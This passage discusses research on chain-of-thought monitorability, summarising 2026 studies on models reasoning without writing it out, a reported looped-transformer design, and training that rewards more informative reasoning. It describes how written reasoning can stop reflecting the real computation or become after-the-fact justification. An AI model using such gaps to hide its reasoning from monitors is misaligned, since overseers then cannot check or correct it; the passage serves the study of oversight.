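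In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes press reports, which OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed, that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer". A looped transformer runs its values through the same layers repeatedly, so a late result can return to an early layer without becoming text. This weakens the second premise of the necessity argument.

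Developers may be able to counter part of this problem through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output. After this training, monitors could better predict unsafe responses from the reasoning, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer. But reasoning written to fit an already settled answer also carries much information about that answer, so the reward alone can't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning that justifies it afterward.
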